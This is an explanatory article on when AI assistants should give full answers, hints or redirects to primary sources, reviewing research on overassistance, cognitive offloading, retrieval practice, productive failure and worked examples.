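# When an AI assistant should send people back to the original source

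## What can an assistant do besides giving the finished answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can answer most questions outright, which is usually what people want. They can also summarise a text, give a hint, or point the person to the primary source, which is the original law, study, dataset or chapter the question is about. Psychologists, education researchers and AI developers disagree about when each response serves people best. One worry is that an assistant's account may be wrong. Another is that cognitive offloading, or using a tool to reduce the mental work of a task, may leave people less able to do the task alone.

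Suppose a student uploads a seven-page economics chapter the day before a test on it and asks an assistant to explain it. The chapter is about how demand responds to price, and it ends with an exercise on what happens to a bus company's revenue when it raises fares by 10 percent and loses 5 percent of its riders. The assistant could respond in at least seven ways, and each leaves a different amount of work to the student.

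| Response | What the student gets | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Revenue rises by 4.5 percent, with the reasoning written out | Read it |
| Summary | Half a page on how price changes affect demand | Apply the idea to the bus company |
| Explanation with quoted passages | The main idea in plain words beside the chapter's own sentences, with page numbers | Compare the explanation with the quotations, then apply it |
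| Hint | A suggestion to compare the two percentages | Work out why the comparison matters and finish the sum |
| Guiding question | A question about what would happen if the company lost 20 percent of its riders | Find the principle as well as the answer |
| Redirect | The page that covers revenue, perhaps with advice on what to look for | Read, understand and apply |
| Refusal to solve | Encouragement to try | Everything |

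A synthesis is a finished account that an AI writes so that the user need not open the source, and a summary is one kind. Hints, guiding questions, redirects and refusals all involve withholding, since the assistant deliberately holds back an answer it could give. The order in the table is rough because sending someone to one paragraph with a note on what to look for may leave them less work than a vague hint, and sending them to a 400-page statute leaves far more work than sending them to a seven-page chapter.

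People who build tutoring software have drawn up similar scales. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes eight levels of help that a tutor can give in two university programming courses. From least to most revealing, the tutor can encourage the student, restate the problem, point to a relevant slide or definition, ask a leading question about the next step, describe the approach in words, walk through an example on a different problem, give an outline of the code with the key lines blank, or show the full solution, which only the instructor can unlock. *AdaTutor* (2026) adds two moves that are hard to rank this way: asking students to justify their reasoning, and setting a student's mistaken reasoning beside a correct alternative.

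When two studies report that students got hints, the students may have received quite different kinds of help. *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (2026) defines a hint as a suggestion that guides the student without revealing the answer. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) also counts the "bottom-out hint", which gives the answer to a student who is completely stuck.

Education researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much help to give, since too much takes over the person's reasoning and too little leaves them stuck. Language models tend to give too much. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took a simulated student, itself a small language model, and showed its reasoning on brain teasers, a little at a time, to four AI models and to 25 people recruited online. The models and people could send the student a message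 at any point. Of the models' messages, 14 percent gave away the full solution and another 45 percent came close, compared with 5 and 30 percent of the people's messages. The people sometimes only confirmed that the student was on the right track, which the models never did. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-5.2, so the result describes those older systems. Because the student was simulated, it is also weak evidence of how human learners would fare.

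### Learning, checking and judging

Whether an assistant's habit of telling people too much harms them depends on why they might need the source. The economics student needs to learn the material, because tomorrow the student will have neither the chapter nor the assistant.

A lawyer who asks whether a supply contract allows termination on 30 days' notice needs to check the assistant's answer against the contract. The answer may be wrong or leave out an exception two pages later, and a mistake would hurt the client. The lawyer wants the clause number and the exact words so that they can check quickly and move on. They may not want to learn more contract law, and a guiding question would be irritating.

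A council member might have to read a consultant's report before voting on whether to close a library. An assistant could summarise the report without error, and the council member may not need to remember any of it in a month. But summarising means choosing which of the report's arguments matter. Voters elected the council member to make that choice, so the member needs the chance to form a judgement from the report itself.

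Agustin (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Guardrails in AI Reading Assistants*, calls the loss of that chance "interpretive displacement", in which the work of making meaning shifts from the reader to the system. Agustin gave a prototype reading assistant a fixed series of ten prompts for each of twelve texts. Its worst lapses were replies that stayed close to the text and sounded like good teaching but did too much of the interpreting, rather than blatant shortcuts. Agustin scored the replies but did not test readers, so the audit clearly describes what might go wrong but does not show that any reader's judgment suffered.

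A person can have any one of these needs without the others. If assistants stopped making mistakes, the lawyer could stop looking up clauses, but the student would still have to sit the test and the council member would still have to vote. The needs also call for different responses. Quoted passages with page numbers are close to ideal for the lawyer, but they help the student less, because the student has to apply the idea to a problem that isn't in the chapter.

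### When there is no text to go back to

A maths exercise or a coding task often has no source to send people back to. In the experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people worked on fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and some of them could get the solution by typing "answer?" into a sidebar. When they did, the finished answer replaced their own attempt at the problem, since there was no text they would otherwise have read.

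For tasks like these, the person's own attempt takes the place of the source, so the assistant redirects them by asking them to try first or to show how far they have got. An attempt also helps the assistant choose a hint. For example, a student who writes 5/6 − 1/3 = 4/3 has plainly subtracted the tops and bottoms separately, and a good hint can start from that mistake.

Some answers can also be checked without a source text. A programmer can run the code, and a student can put a solution back into the equation. Pisan's tutor can compile a student's code and run it against tests. The language model only describes the outcome, because Pisan does not trust it to decide whether code is correct. Many programming questions do have a source text, though, such as the manual for a software library, and then the assistant can send the programmer there.

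### Scores with help and scores without it

Liu and colleagues describe a mentor who walks a student through one coding problem after another, until it becomes clear that the student is learning to rely on help and not to code. The mentor had seen each solved problem as progress, confusing the student's performance with learning.

*Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) defines performance as what people visibly do during a task, often with outside support, and learning as a lasting change that lets them keep a skill and apply it elsewhere on their own. It gives the example of a student who crams, does well on a test the next morning and later remembers little of the material. *Learning versus performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review that traces the distinction back decades, concludes that performance during training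 is often an unreliable guide to learning. Some conditions that slow people down in practice, which psychologists call desirable difficulties, improve what they retain.

In an invented example, two groups of students practise on 20 problems. The group with an assistant gets 18 right on average, and the group working alone gets 12. The next day, both groups face 20 new problems without help, and the group that had the assistant gets 11 right while the other gets 13. The assisted group did better by six problems in practice but worse by two on unassisted performance, meaning how well people do once the AI is gone. The practice scores alone couldn't have shown this, because they would have been the same if the assisted group had gotten 15 right on the second day.

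Researchers have often measured how well students perform with AI instead of how much they learn. Yan and colleagues criticise Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis of 69 studies, which set out to measure how ChatGPT and similar tools affect student learning and reported a large gain in "academic performance". According to *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog post on the same meta-analysis, that estimate drew on 51 studies. Nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it. The pooled estimate therefore can't be used to determine how much students learned.

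How well someone performs without the assistant isn't always the right measure either. It is the only measure that counts for the student with a test tomorrow. But the lawyer will still have the assistant next week, and a client cares whether the advice is right, however the lawyer arrived at it.

### How to read a trial

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study a seven-page excerpt from an introductory economics textbook. Some had only the text, while others also had an AI tutor for all or part of the time. Everyone then took the same 25-question test without the text or the tutor.

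The students who had only the text were the control group, the participants who did not get the help under test. Students were assigned to groups at random, which makes the study a randomised trial. If they had chosen their own group, the keenest or the most confused might have picked the tutor, and any gap in scores might reflect that choice. As J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* explains, random assignment removes systematic differences of this kind. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow, so a trial with 30 people deserves less trust than one with 300.

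Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that some studies give the control group an active alternative to AI, such as a well-designed physics class or a human tutor. A poor result for AI in such a study may only mean that the alternative was very good.

Researchers can also undo random assignment by accident. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues dropped everyone who failed to solve at least three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The final analysis kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the control group, so many of the weakest people had been removed from the control group but not from the AI group. That would exaggerate any harm from the AI. The researchers saw the problem and ran a second experiment, screening people with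 a short test before anyone had the AI. People who had used the AI still did worse on their own, but the gap was less than half as large.

In the second experiment, people with the AI who said they had mainly asked for hints later solved 76 percent of the test problems alone, against 65 percent for those who said they had mainly asked for answers. But people weren't randomly assigned to ask for hints, so those who did may have been more motivated to begin with. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the gap as cause and effect.

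Because every study uses its own test, researchers usually report results in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. When scores follow the familiar bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. To get an effect size, Kraft (2020) explains, one takes the difference between the two groups' averages and divides it by the SD:

effect size = (average of the group with help − average of the control group) ÷ SD

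In the invented example, the gap on the second day was two problems. That is an effect of −0.5 SD if the SD was four problems, but only −0.25 SD if scores were more spread out and the SD was eight.

Fischer and colleagues found that access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.43 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

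An effect of 0.23 SD is small by the traditional rule of the statistician Jacob Cohen, which counts 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but Cohen based that rule on a handful of psychology experiments from the 1960s. Kraft reviewed almost 750 randomised trials in education and found a median effect of just 0.10 SD, as the Center for Global Development's *We Need Interventions that Improve Student Learning* reports. Kraft's proposed scale counts effects under 0.05 SD as small and those of 0.20 SD or more as large, which makes 0.23 SD a large effect. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) puts 36 percent of effects below 0.05 SD.

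Comparing the Berlin tutor with school tutoring on that scale is misleading. The Berlin tutor did very well, matching the 0.23 SD gain in maths that Kraft cites for a programme of intensive individual tutoring built into the school day, but its students took a test on seven pages they had just read, while the tutoring programme had to raise general achievement in maths. Kraft finds that effects are often two to four times larger on tests that researchers design around their own intervention than on broad standardised tests, and that they tend to be larger when measured straight away than months later. Most experiments with AI assistants use short tests designed by the researchers, often given on the same day, so their effects will look large beside those of ordinary school programmes.

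The choice of unit can mislead readers even within one study. Contractor and Reyes had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then tested them unaided immediately and again a week later. Students allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test, or 0.28 SD. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. The lead shrank by almost half in points but by only a quarter in standard deviations, because scores on the later test were less spread out. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Are the Impacts of International Education Interventions?* recommends translating effects into something concrete for this reason. One study in Liberia did so by reporting a gain of 0.16 SD as four more words read per minute.

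## What happens to memory when people hand mental work to a tool?

Cognitive offloading is much older than AI. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as any physical action that makes a task take less thought, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. In the Psychonomic Society's *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, Gilbert gives the example of writing down a shopping list. The list stores only what the shopper has already decided to buy, whereas someone who asks an assistant for a summary also hands over the choice of what matters.

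People offload more when remembering is hard and the tool is easy to use, but their decisions also depend on beliefs about their own memory, which can be wrong. *Offloading items from memory* describes work by Gilbert in which people with less confidence in their memory offloaded more, even when their confidence was unrelated to how well they remembered. According to *Get the unbalance right*, people tend to offload more than they need to, and do so more if they have previously been allowed to offload.

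PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes an experiment that shows how quickly people can form a habit of relying on Google. One group answered hard trivia questions with Google and another answered from memory. Both groups then got easier questions and could use Google if they liked. The people who had used it before were more likely to use it again, and 30 percent of them didn't try to answer a single easy question from memory.

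### Remembering where instead of what

The best-known experiments on computers and memory come from a 2011 paper in *Science* by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner. *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world* (Flusberg and Ramos, 2018) describes one in which people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, believing it would either save or erase them. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements later recalled more of them, whether or not the researchers had asked them to remember. The 2011 paper also reported that people who expected to have the information later were better at remembering where to find it. The British Psychological Society pointed out at the time that the study did not involve the internet, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect.

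Other researchers later failed to reproduce one of the paper's findings, but that finding was not about memory. Sparrow and colleagues had asked people easy or hard trivia questions, then timed how quickly they named the colour of words. After hard questions, people were slower with words like "Google", supposedly because they were already thinking about looking up the answers. A large replication project found no such effect in 2018. Sparrow objected, among other things, that the project had shown each word too often and used outdated computer terms. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, tried again with newer words, such as "Spotify", and showed each word only once. After hard questions, the 89 people in the analysis averaged 821 milliseconds for internet words and 825 for other words. The results were about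 five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

The difference between saved and erased statements has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021) found it in two experiments, but only when a practice round had shown people that the computer saved things reliably. *Internet use, users, and cognition* also found that people recalled more of the statements they thought the computer had erased. But it found no significant difference between how well people recalled the statements and the folders that held them. So there is good evidence that people remember less of what they expect to find again, but weaker evidence that they remember where it is instead.

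### Faster work and weaker memory

In experiments with saved files, researchers can only infer that people made less effort to remember. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured offloading directly. They gave 172 students a tablet with a pattern of 12 everyday objects on one side and an empty grid on the other. The students had to rebuild the pattern in the grid, but they could see only one side at a time. They could memorise several objects before switching sides, or offload by looking back often and relying on the screen. Half the students had to wait two seconds each time they opened the pattern, which made looking back less convenient.

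Students who didn't have to wait looked at each pattern 3.6 times on average, versus 2.3 for those who did. They also finished sooner (49 seconds versus 55, excluding the waiting time) and made no more mistakes than the others. But after 20 patterns and two other short tasks, the researchers gave everyone a surprise memory test. The students who hadn't had to wait put 5.9 of the 12 objects in the right places, while the others placed 7.1 correctly, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations.

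Grinschgl and colleagues' later experiments are more relevant to a student using an AI assistant the night before a test, because that student knows the test is coming. In the second, which used patterns of eight objects, they warned half the students about the memory test. The warned students offloaded less and remembered more. But even among the warned students, those who could look back without waiting later placed 5.2 objects correctly, compared with 6.3 for those who had to wait.

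The third experiment used 12 objects again and forced some students to offload as much as possible by letting them copy only one object per look.

| Condition | Seconds per pattern | Objects later placed correctly, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose, not warned | 43 | 4.7 |
| Free to choose, warned | 45 | 5.2 |
| One object at a time, not warned | 35 | 1.8 |
| One object at a time, warned | 45 | 4.2 |

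The warning more than doubled the score of the students who had to copy one object at a time, bringing it close to the score of those who could choose. Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that these students memorised the pattern with the mental capacity that offloading had freed. They also took ten seconds longer over each pattern than unwarned students copying the same way, so memorising seems to have used up the time that offloading would have saved. People can learn while relying on a tool, but in this experiment they did so only when they had a reason to.

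### What people do with the freed effort

Forgetting what a computer has stored can even help people learn something new. Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, had 20 students study pairs of ten-word lists. Half the time, the students saved the first list before opening the second, knowing that they could study the first again before being tested on it. The rest of the time, they closed the first list without saving it. They recalled 43 percent of the second list when they had saved the first, and 33 percent when they hadn't. In further experiments, saving didn't help when it was unreliable or when the first list was too short to interfere with remembering the second.

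Flusberg and Ramos found the same benefit with paper lists. Their 50 students recalled 3.9 words from the second list after filing the first in a folder, but only 3.3 after shredding it. Similarly, an assistant that kept track of the definitions in an economics chapter might leave a student freer to concentrate on the chapter's main principle, but that would help only if the student didn't also need to know the definitions.

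Other kinds of saving seem to weaken memory without a clear benefit. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) reports seven experiments, with 892 students in total, in which students looked at pictures on their phones, mostly of artworks, and took screenshots of some or all of them. In every experiment, students remembered the pictures they had captured less well than the ones they had only viewed. In one, students who took screenshots later recognised 61 percent of the works, while students who only looked recognised 88 percent. Taking screenshots didn't help them do mental arithmetic afterwards, and in another experiment students were worse at remembering which works they had captured than which they had only viewed. The only benefit was a modest improvement in recall of a second set of pictures, which appeared only when the researchers marked the test leniently.

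In most of these experiments, the students weren't trying to memorise the art, so taking a screenshot may not have relieved them of much. Students in the word-list experiments were struggling to hold ten words in mind and could stop trying to remember them. Someone who pastes an unread chapter into an assistant is more like the screenshot students, since they haven't yet learned anything they could safely set aside.

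### Mistaking the tool's knowledge for one's own

Looking things up can also distort people's sense of what they know. Fisher, a psychologist, published nine experiments on this with Goddu and Keil in 2015. People who had searched online for explanations rated their own knowledge more highly afterwards. Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge* notes that they did so even on topics unrelated to their searches. The unrelated topics matter because someone who has just read about a topic knows more about it and could reasonably give themselves a higher rating.

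According to the paper's abstract, quoted by the blog Information Literacy (2015), the effect remained when the researchers controlled for how long people spent and what they read, and it wasn't just general overconfidence. The searchers also expected their brains to be more active while they answered unrelated questions, which suggests that they were thinking of knowledge in their own heads rather than what they could explain with the internet's help. The blog says the effect appeared even when a search turned up nothing.

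Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the effect again in four experiments that compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of how doctors judge their own expertise, cites six studies that found this kind of illusion after people used the internet or other outside sources, and one that did not.

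One explanation is that search engines are so fast and easy to reach that people seldom notice where their own knowledge ends. Fisher contrasts them with calling a friend who is good at trivia or looking in an encyclopedia, when it was obvious that the answer came from somewhere else. This may happen even when people don't search. *Too humble for words* describes research in which people rated their own ability to explain a natural phenomenon more highly after hearing that experts understood it.

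A chatbot could make the confusion worse. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) argue in *The calculator analogy* that language models make it harder to tell knowing something from appearing to know it, because their polished answers seem complete. A calculator gives only a number, which the user still has to interpret. They base this argument on how the tools work and did not test whether chatbot users overrate themselves.

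An inflated self-assessment matters less if people will still have the tool when they need it. The review of doctors' expertise notes that a doctor who judges their ability with a medical database open may be right, if they will have the same database at work. But a student who feels ready for a closed-book test after an hour with an assistant may stop studying too soon.

### Would the same happen over years of using AI?

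Offloading is often the sensible choice. In Grinschgl and colleagues' first experiment, the students who looked back more did their assigned task faster and just as accurately. A lawyer who memorised every contract would be wasting time. Forgetting an item is different from losing a skill. A student may forget what happened to the bus company's revenue and still be able to work it out.

Research on calculators supports this distinction. Voinea and colleagues review four meta-analyses of calculators and computers in maths teaching and report no sign of a general loss of mathematical skill. Students who practised with calculators and then took tests without them gained little but lost nothing. The comparison with AI is only partly reassuring, because a student with a calculator still has to decide which numbers to enter and what the result means, whereas an AI assistant can do both.

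Offloading may also make people worse at noticing errors in what they have stored. In *Offloading Information to an External Store*, people who expected to have their written lists during a memory test recalled fewer of the words they had written, and more often "remembered" words that had never been on the list. One explanation is that they had kept the general meaning but lost the exact wording. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers secretly added items to the information people had stored. People rarely noticed, and often remembered the added items as real. If the same is true of an assistant's notes on a contract, a lawyer can't count on memory to catch a clause in the notes that was never in the contract, and has to check the contract itself.

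The laboratory findings would carry over to years of AI use only if the assistant replaced thinking that people would otherwise have done. Someone who would never have read a 400-page statute doesn't remember less of it because they read a summary. People would also have to trust the assistant, since in the experiments saving neither hurt nor helped memory when it seemed unreliable. That suggests people may remember less of what assistants tell them as assistants become more dependable.

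The forgetting would also have to add up to more than lost facts. Storm thinks it could. In an article from UC Santa Cruz (2018), he argues that people used to Google retrieve information from memory less often, and so miss chances to build the mental structures that organise what they know. The trivia experiment is consistent with the first half of that argument, but it tracked people's choices over a few rounds of questions, not their understanding over years. People might also use the effort they save to learn something else, which could make up for the loss.

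Risko told Technology Networks in 2016 that there was little research on the lasting effects of offloading, and a decade later Voinea and colleagues write that there are no long-term studies of language models yet. Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments test skill more directly, but they can't show whether the harm lasts or builds up, because people took the final test as soon as they lost the AI, after a session of only 10 to 15 minutes.

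## When does difficulty help learning, and when does it get in the way?

People remember less when a tool spares them the effort of remembering, but not all effort is useful. A student with a badly photocopied chapter works harder and may learn less. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork have tried to explain which kinds of effort help learning. In *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction* (2023), they write that they have sometimes regretted the term "desirable difficulty" because teachers may take it to mean that a harder lesson is always better.

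### Two kinds of memory strength

In the Bjorks' 1992 theory, every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well someone has learned a thing and connected it with what else they know. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment, given the cues around them. The address of a shop someone first visited this morning has high retrieval strength today but almost no storage strength. The name of their best friend from primary school has high storage strength, but they may struggle to recall it if they lost touch years ago.

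The Bjorks assume that storage strength never falls, while retrieval strength fades as time passes and the surroundings change. Studying something again raises both, and recalling it raises them more than rereading does. But the easier something is to retrieve at that moment, the less storage strength a person gains by going over it again.

Suppose the economics student reads the chapter's main principle at four o'clock and rereads it ten minutes later. The principle is still fresh, so the second reading adds little storage strength. If the student instead rereads it after dinner, having half forgotten it, the same few minutes of study add more, especially if the student tries to recall the principle before looking.

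The student can't feel any of this happening, because people notice only how easily something comes to mind. After two readings in a row, the chapter seems familiar and the student recalls the principle at once, partly because the page is still there as a prompt, which it won't be during the test. Bjork and Bjork call this an "illusion of comprehension", and it leads people to prefer ineffective ways of studying.

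Trying two ways of studying doesn't reliably show people which one teaches them more. Bjork and Bjork describe an experiment in which people learned categories better when the examples were mixed together than when they came one category at a time. Most of them still believed that the separate blocks had worked better, even when the researchers told them that 90 percent of people learn more from mixing.

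School pupils have misjudged AI help in a similar way. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (2025), Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues had 405 pupils in England study two passages. Three days later, the pupils understood and remembered more when they had taken notes, with or without a language model, than when they had used the model alone. Yet most preferred the model to note-taking and thought it had helped them more.

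### Recalling, producing and waiting

The best-known evidence for the Bjorks' account comes from experiments on self-testing. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember of the other, without finding out what they had got wrong.

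Students who took the final test five minutes later remembered 81 percent of the passage they had reread and 75 percent of the one they had tried to recall. Students who waited two days did better on the passage they had tried to recall, remembering 68 percent of it and 54 percent of the reread one. After a week, the figures were 56 and 42 percent, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations.

In a second experiment, 180 students worked on one passage over four periods, then rated how well they expected to remember it in a week.

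| What the students did | Times they read the passage | Expected memory, out of 7 | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only read were the most confident and remembered the least a week later. This comparison slightly favors self-testing, because the recall periods lasted ten minutes and the reading periods only five. But the same reversal appeared in the first experiment, where both activities got equal time.

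Rereading produced better results after five minutes, but recalling did after two days. The advantage shifted somewhere in between, so neither experiment shows which one a student should do the night before a test.

Producing an answer can help even when it takes only a second or two. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) had 24 students go through 100 cards with pairs of words. Half the students read complete pairs aloud, such as "rapid" and "fast". The others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to supply a synonym starting with that letter. They later recognised more of the second words than the readers did.

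In another of Slamecka and Graf's experiments, though, producing a word helped students recognise that word later but not the cue word they had needed to produce it. If the same is true of studying with an assistant, a student who fills in the last line of a solution may remember that line but little of the reasoning the assistant supplied.

*Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 310 experiments of this kind. On average, people remembered 58 percent of what they produced and 48 percent of what they read. The gap fell from ten percentage points to about eight after adjusting for the possibility that journals favoured positive results.

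Harder tasks didn't produce a bigger benefit. In the experiments that varied difficulty, people gained about 18 points from producing answers in easy tasks and 17 in hard ones. They gained nothing from producing meaningless strings of letters, which they remembered 44 percent of the time whether or not they had produced them. So effort alone can't explain the benefit, and it seems to matter more that people draw on something they already know.

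How freely people could answer may matter too. They remembered 64 percent of their answers when the task left them relatively free and 53 percent when it tightly limited what they could say. These figures come largely from different experiments, so other differences could explain part of the gap. But they give some reason to suspect that a hint that nearly gives away the answer also removes some of the benefit of finding it.

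Waiting between study sessions is another desirable difficulty, and the best wait depends on how long after the review the test comes. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) taught more than 1,350 people a set of facts, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them later. For a test one week after the review, the best gap was 20 to 40 percent of that week, or about one and a half to three days. For a test one year after the review, it was 5 to 10 percent of the year, or roughly three to five weeks.

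The website Mempowered reports that the best gap between studying and reviewing improved recall by 64 percent compared with reviewing after three minutes. Longer gaps gradually lowered scores again, so people can also forget too much before they review.

Evidence from ordinary courses is encouraging but harder to interpret. Bjork and Bjork report that Florida International University rebuilt its law teaching around methods like these. Its students had ranked about fifth among Florida's law schools on the bar exam, and then came first in seven of ten exams. But the university changed many things at once, and there was no control group.

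### Trying before anyone has explained

Students in these experiments were mostly recalling things they had just read or words they had known for years. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, has tested whether people also benefit from attempting problems that nobody has taught them to solve, a method he calls "productive failure".

*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a study of 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore. Some of them, working in groups, got a table of the goals that three footballers had scored in each of 20 years, and had 40 minutes to invent a formula showing which player was the most consistent. Kapur had given the players the same average and range, so the obvious measures couldn't separate them. Each group came up with six ideas on average, but none found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked. The teacher then compared their ideas and explained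 the standard deviation.

Other classes, with the same teacher and the same amount of lesson time, learned the formula first through worked examples and then worked on the footballer problem. On a test the next day, the students who had tried the problem first were better at explaining why the formula works and at adapting it to unfamiliar problems, but no better at calculating with it. Kapur assigned whole classes rather than individual students, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

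A later meta-analysis, which Kapur co-wrote, covered 166 comparisons and more than 12,000 people. Trying problems before being taught improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 SD (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The effect reached 0.58 SD when teachers followed Kapur's design closely, which included choosing problems students could make some progress on and building the lesson on their attempts. But children in second to fifth grade tended to do better when the teaching came first.

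The students in these studies always got the full explanation in the end. Kapur and Roll describe their method as delaying information, and they don't claim that students would have learned as much if the teacher had never explained anything. They also advise teachers to save the method for a few big ideas each semester.

### When struggling teaches nothing

Psychologist John Sweller's cognitive load theory gives a reason to explain things first. People can hold only a few pieces of information in mind at once. A beginner with an unfamiliar problem has to keep track of the goal, the current position and the possible next moves, and try those moves one after another. That search can take up all their attention, so they may find the right answer without noticing why it was right and be just as lost on the next problem.

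A worked example is a problem with its solution written out step by step, so the student can concentrate on why each step follows. According to *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma*, many studies have found that worked examples help students learn, particularly those who know little about the subject. Psychologists call this the worked-example effect.

As students improve, the advantage can shrink and then reverse, which is known as the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows the steps has to read them anyway and match them against their own method. They also lose a chance to practise recalling the method, which by the Bjorks' account would have strengthened their memory of it.

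The expertise reversal effect doesn't always appear. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* compared worked examples with three alternatives: examples with mistakes for students to find and fix, problems with tutoring, and problems without help. Worked examples took the least time and mental effort, but the researchers did not find that novices and more knowledgeable students benefited from different materials. The effect is therefore better treated as a reason to check what someone knows than as a rule about which help to give.

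Research on worked examples conflicts with research on desirable difficulties less than it seems to. Slamecka and Graf's students already knew the word "fast", and Roediger and Karpicke's students could recall about 70 percent of a passage at the first attempt. These experiments show that retrieval helps people who already have some relevant knowledge. Bjork and Bjork accept this limit, writing that a difficulty is undesirable if the learner lacks the background knowledge or skills to respond to it successfully. A failed attempt can still be useful if it brings relevant knowledge to mind before the explanation, as it did for the Singapore students, who already knew about averages and graphs.

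Researchers still disagree about how to teach students who know enough to begin a problem but not enough to finish it. Cognitive load theory implies that they should be taught first, while Kapur favours letting them try the problem first. His results suggest that the better order depends partly on the goal, since trying first helped students understand an idea but gave them no advantage in carrying out a procedure.

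### One equation, two students

The assistance dilemma is how to choose between these approaches from moment to moment. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, which draws on work by the education researchers Koedinger and Aleven, describes it as central to the long debate between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. Koedinger and Aleven don't expect either side to win, and want researchers to work out how much help is best for a given goal and state of knowledge.

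VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a 1975 study in which Wood and Middleton found that children assembling a puzzle learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly showed the child how to put the whole puzzle together and then asked the child to do it, with results that Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". A demonstration like this is a kind of worked example, so worked examples can fail too. These children may have struggled because they had to remember every step at once.

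The equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8 shows how the right amount of help can change within a single problem. The full solution is:

3x − 6 = x + 8  
2x − 6 = 8  
2x = 14  
x = 7

A novice who can solve equations like 3x − 6 = x + 8 but has never multiplied out a bracket might be given 3(x − 2) = x + 8. The novice multiplies only the x, writes 3x − 2 = x + 8, and gets x = 5. Putting 5 back into the original equation gives 9 on the left and 13 on the right, so the novice can see that the answer is wrong. But they don't know enough to work out why, and another ten minutes of trying probably won't help.

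The assistant should explain that three lots of (x − 2) contain three x's and three −2's. It could then show a similar example, such as 2(x + 3) = x + 10, which becomes 2x + 6 = x + 10 and gives x = 4. After that, the novice can return to 3(x − 2). Once they have written 3x − 6 = x + 8, the assistant should stop helping, because they already know how to do the rest and need the practice.

An advanced student who has solved dozens of these equations would learn almost nothing from the same explanation. If this student also answers x = 5, it is probably a slip, and suggesting that they put 5 back into the equation should be enough. The assistant could make practice more useful by returning to this kind of equation a few days later. It could also include 3(x − 2) = 3x + 8, which has no solution because it reduces to −6 = 8. That would make the advanced student stop and think, but it might convince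 the novice that they had misunderstood brackets again.

### What the theory predicts about AI help

If a student could have worked out an answer, getting it from an assistant should improve their performance during practice and make them more confident, but they should do worse when they later try the task alone. Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments fit that prediction. If the student couldn't have worked it out, they should learn more with a clear explanation than without one. The same assistant could therefore help one student and harm another in the same class, and a trial that reports only the average might find no effect.

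The Bjorks' account also predicts that tests taken straight after studying will make easy help look better than it is. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the AI users' lead did shrink within a week, but it didn't disappear, so the AI must have done more than make the topic feel familiar.

An explanation should also teach more when it follows an attempt than when it comes first, at least when the goal is to understand an idea and the student knows enough to make a real attempt. This is one argument for AI tutors that give hints before answers. It is less clear that reading a text counts as an attempt, and one experiment that made people read before using AI found no benefit.

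Nobody can measure storage strength directly, so the Bjorks' theory predicts the direction of an effect but not how long a student should struggle or how much a hint should reveal. Researchers can also easily explain away a bad result by saying that the difficulty must have been undesirable. To test the theory fairly, they would have to say in advance which students know enough to benefit.

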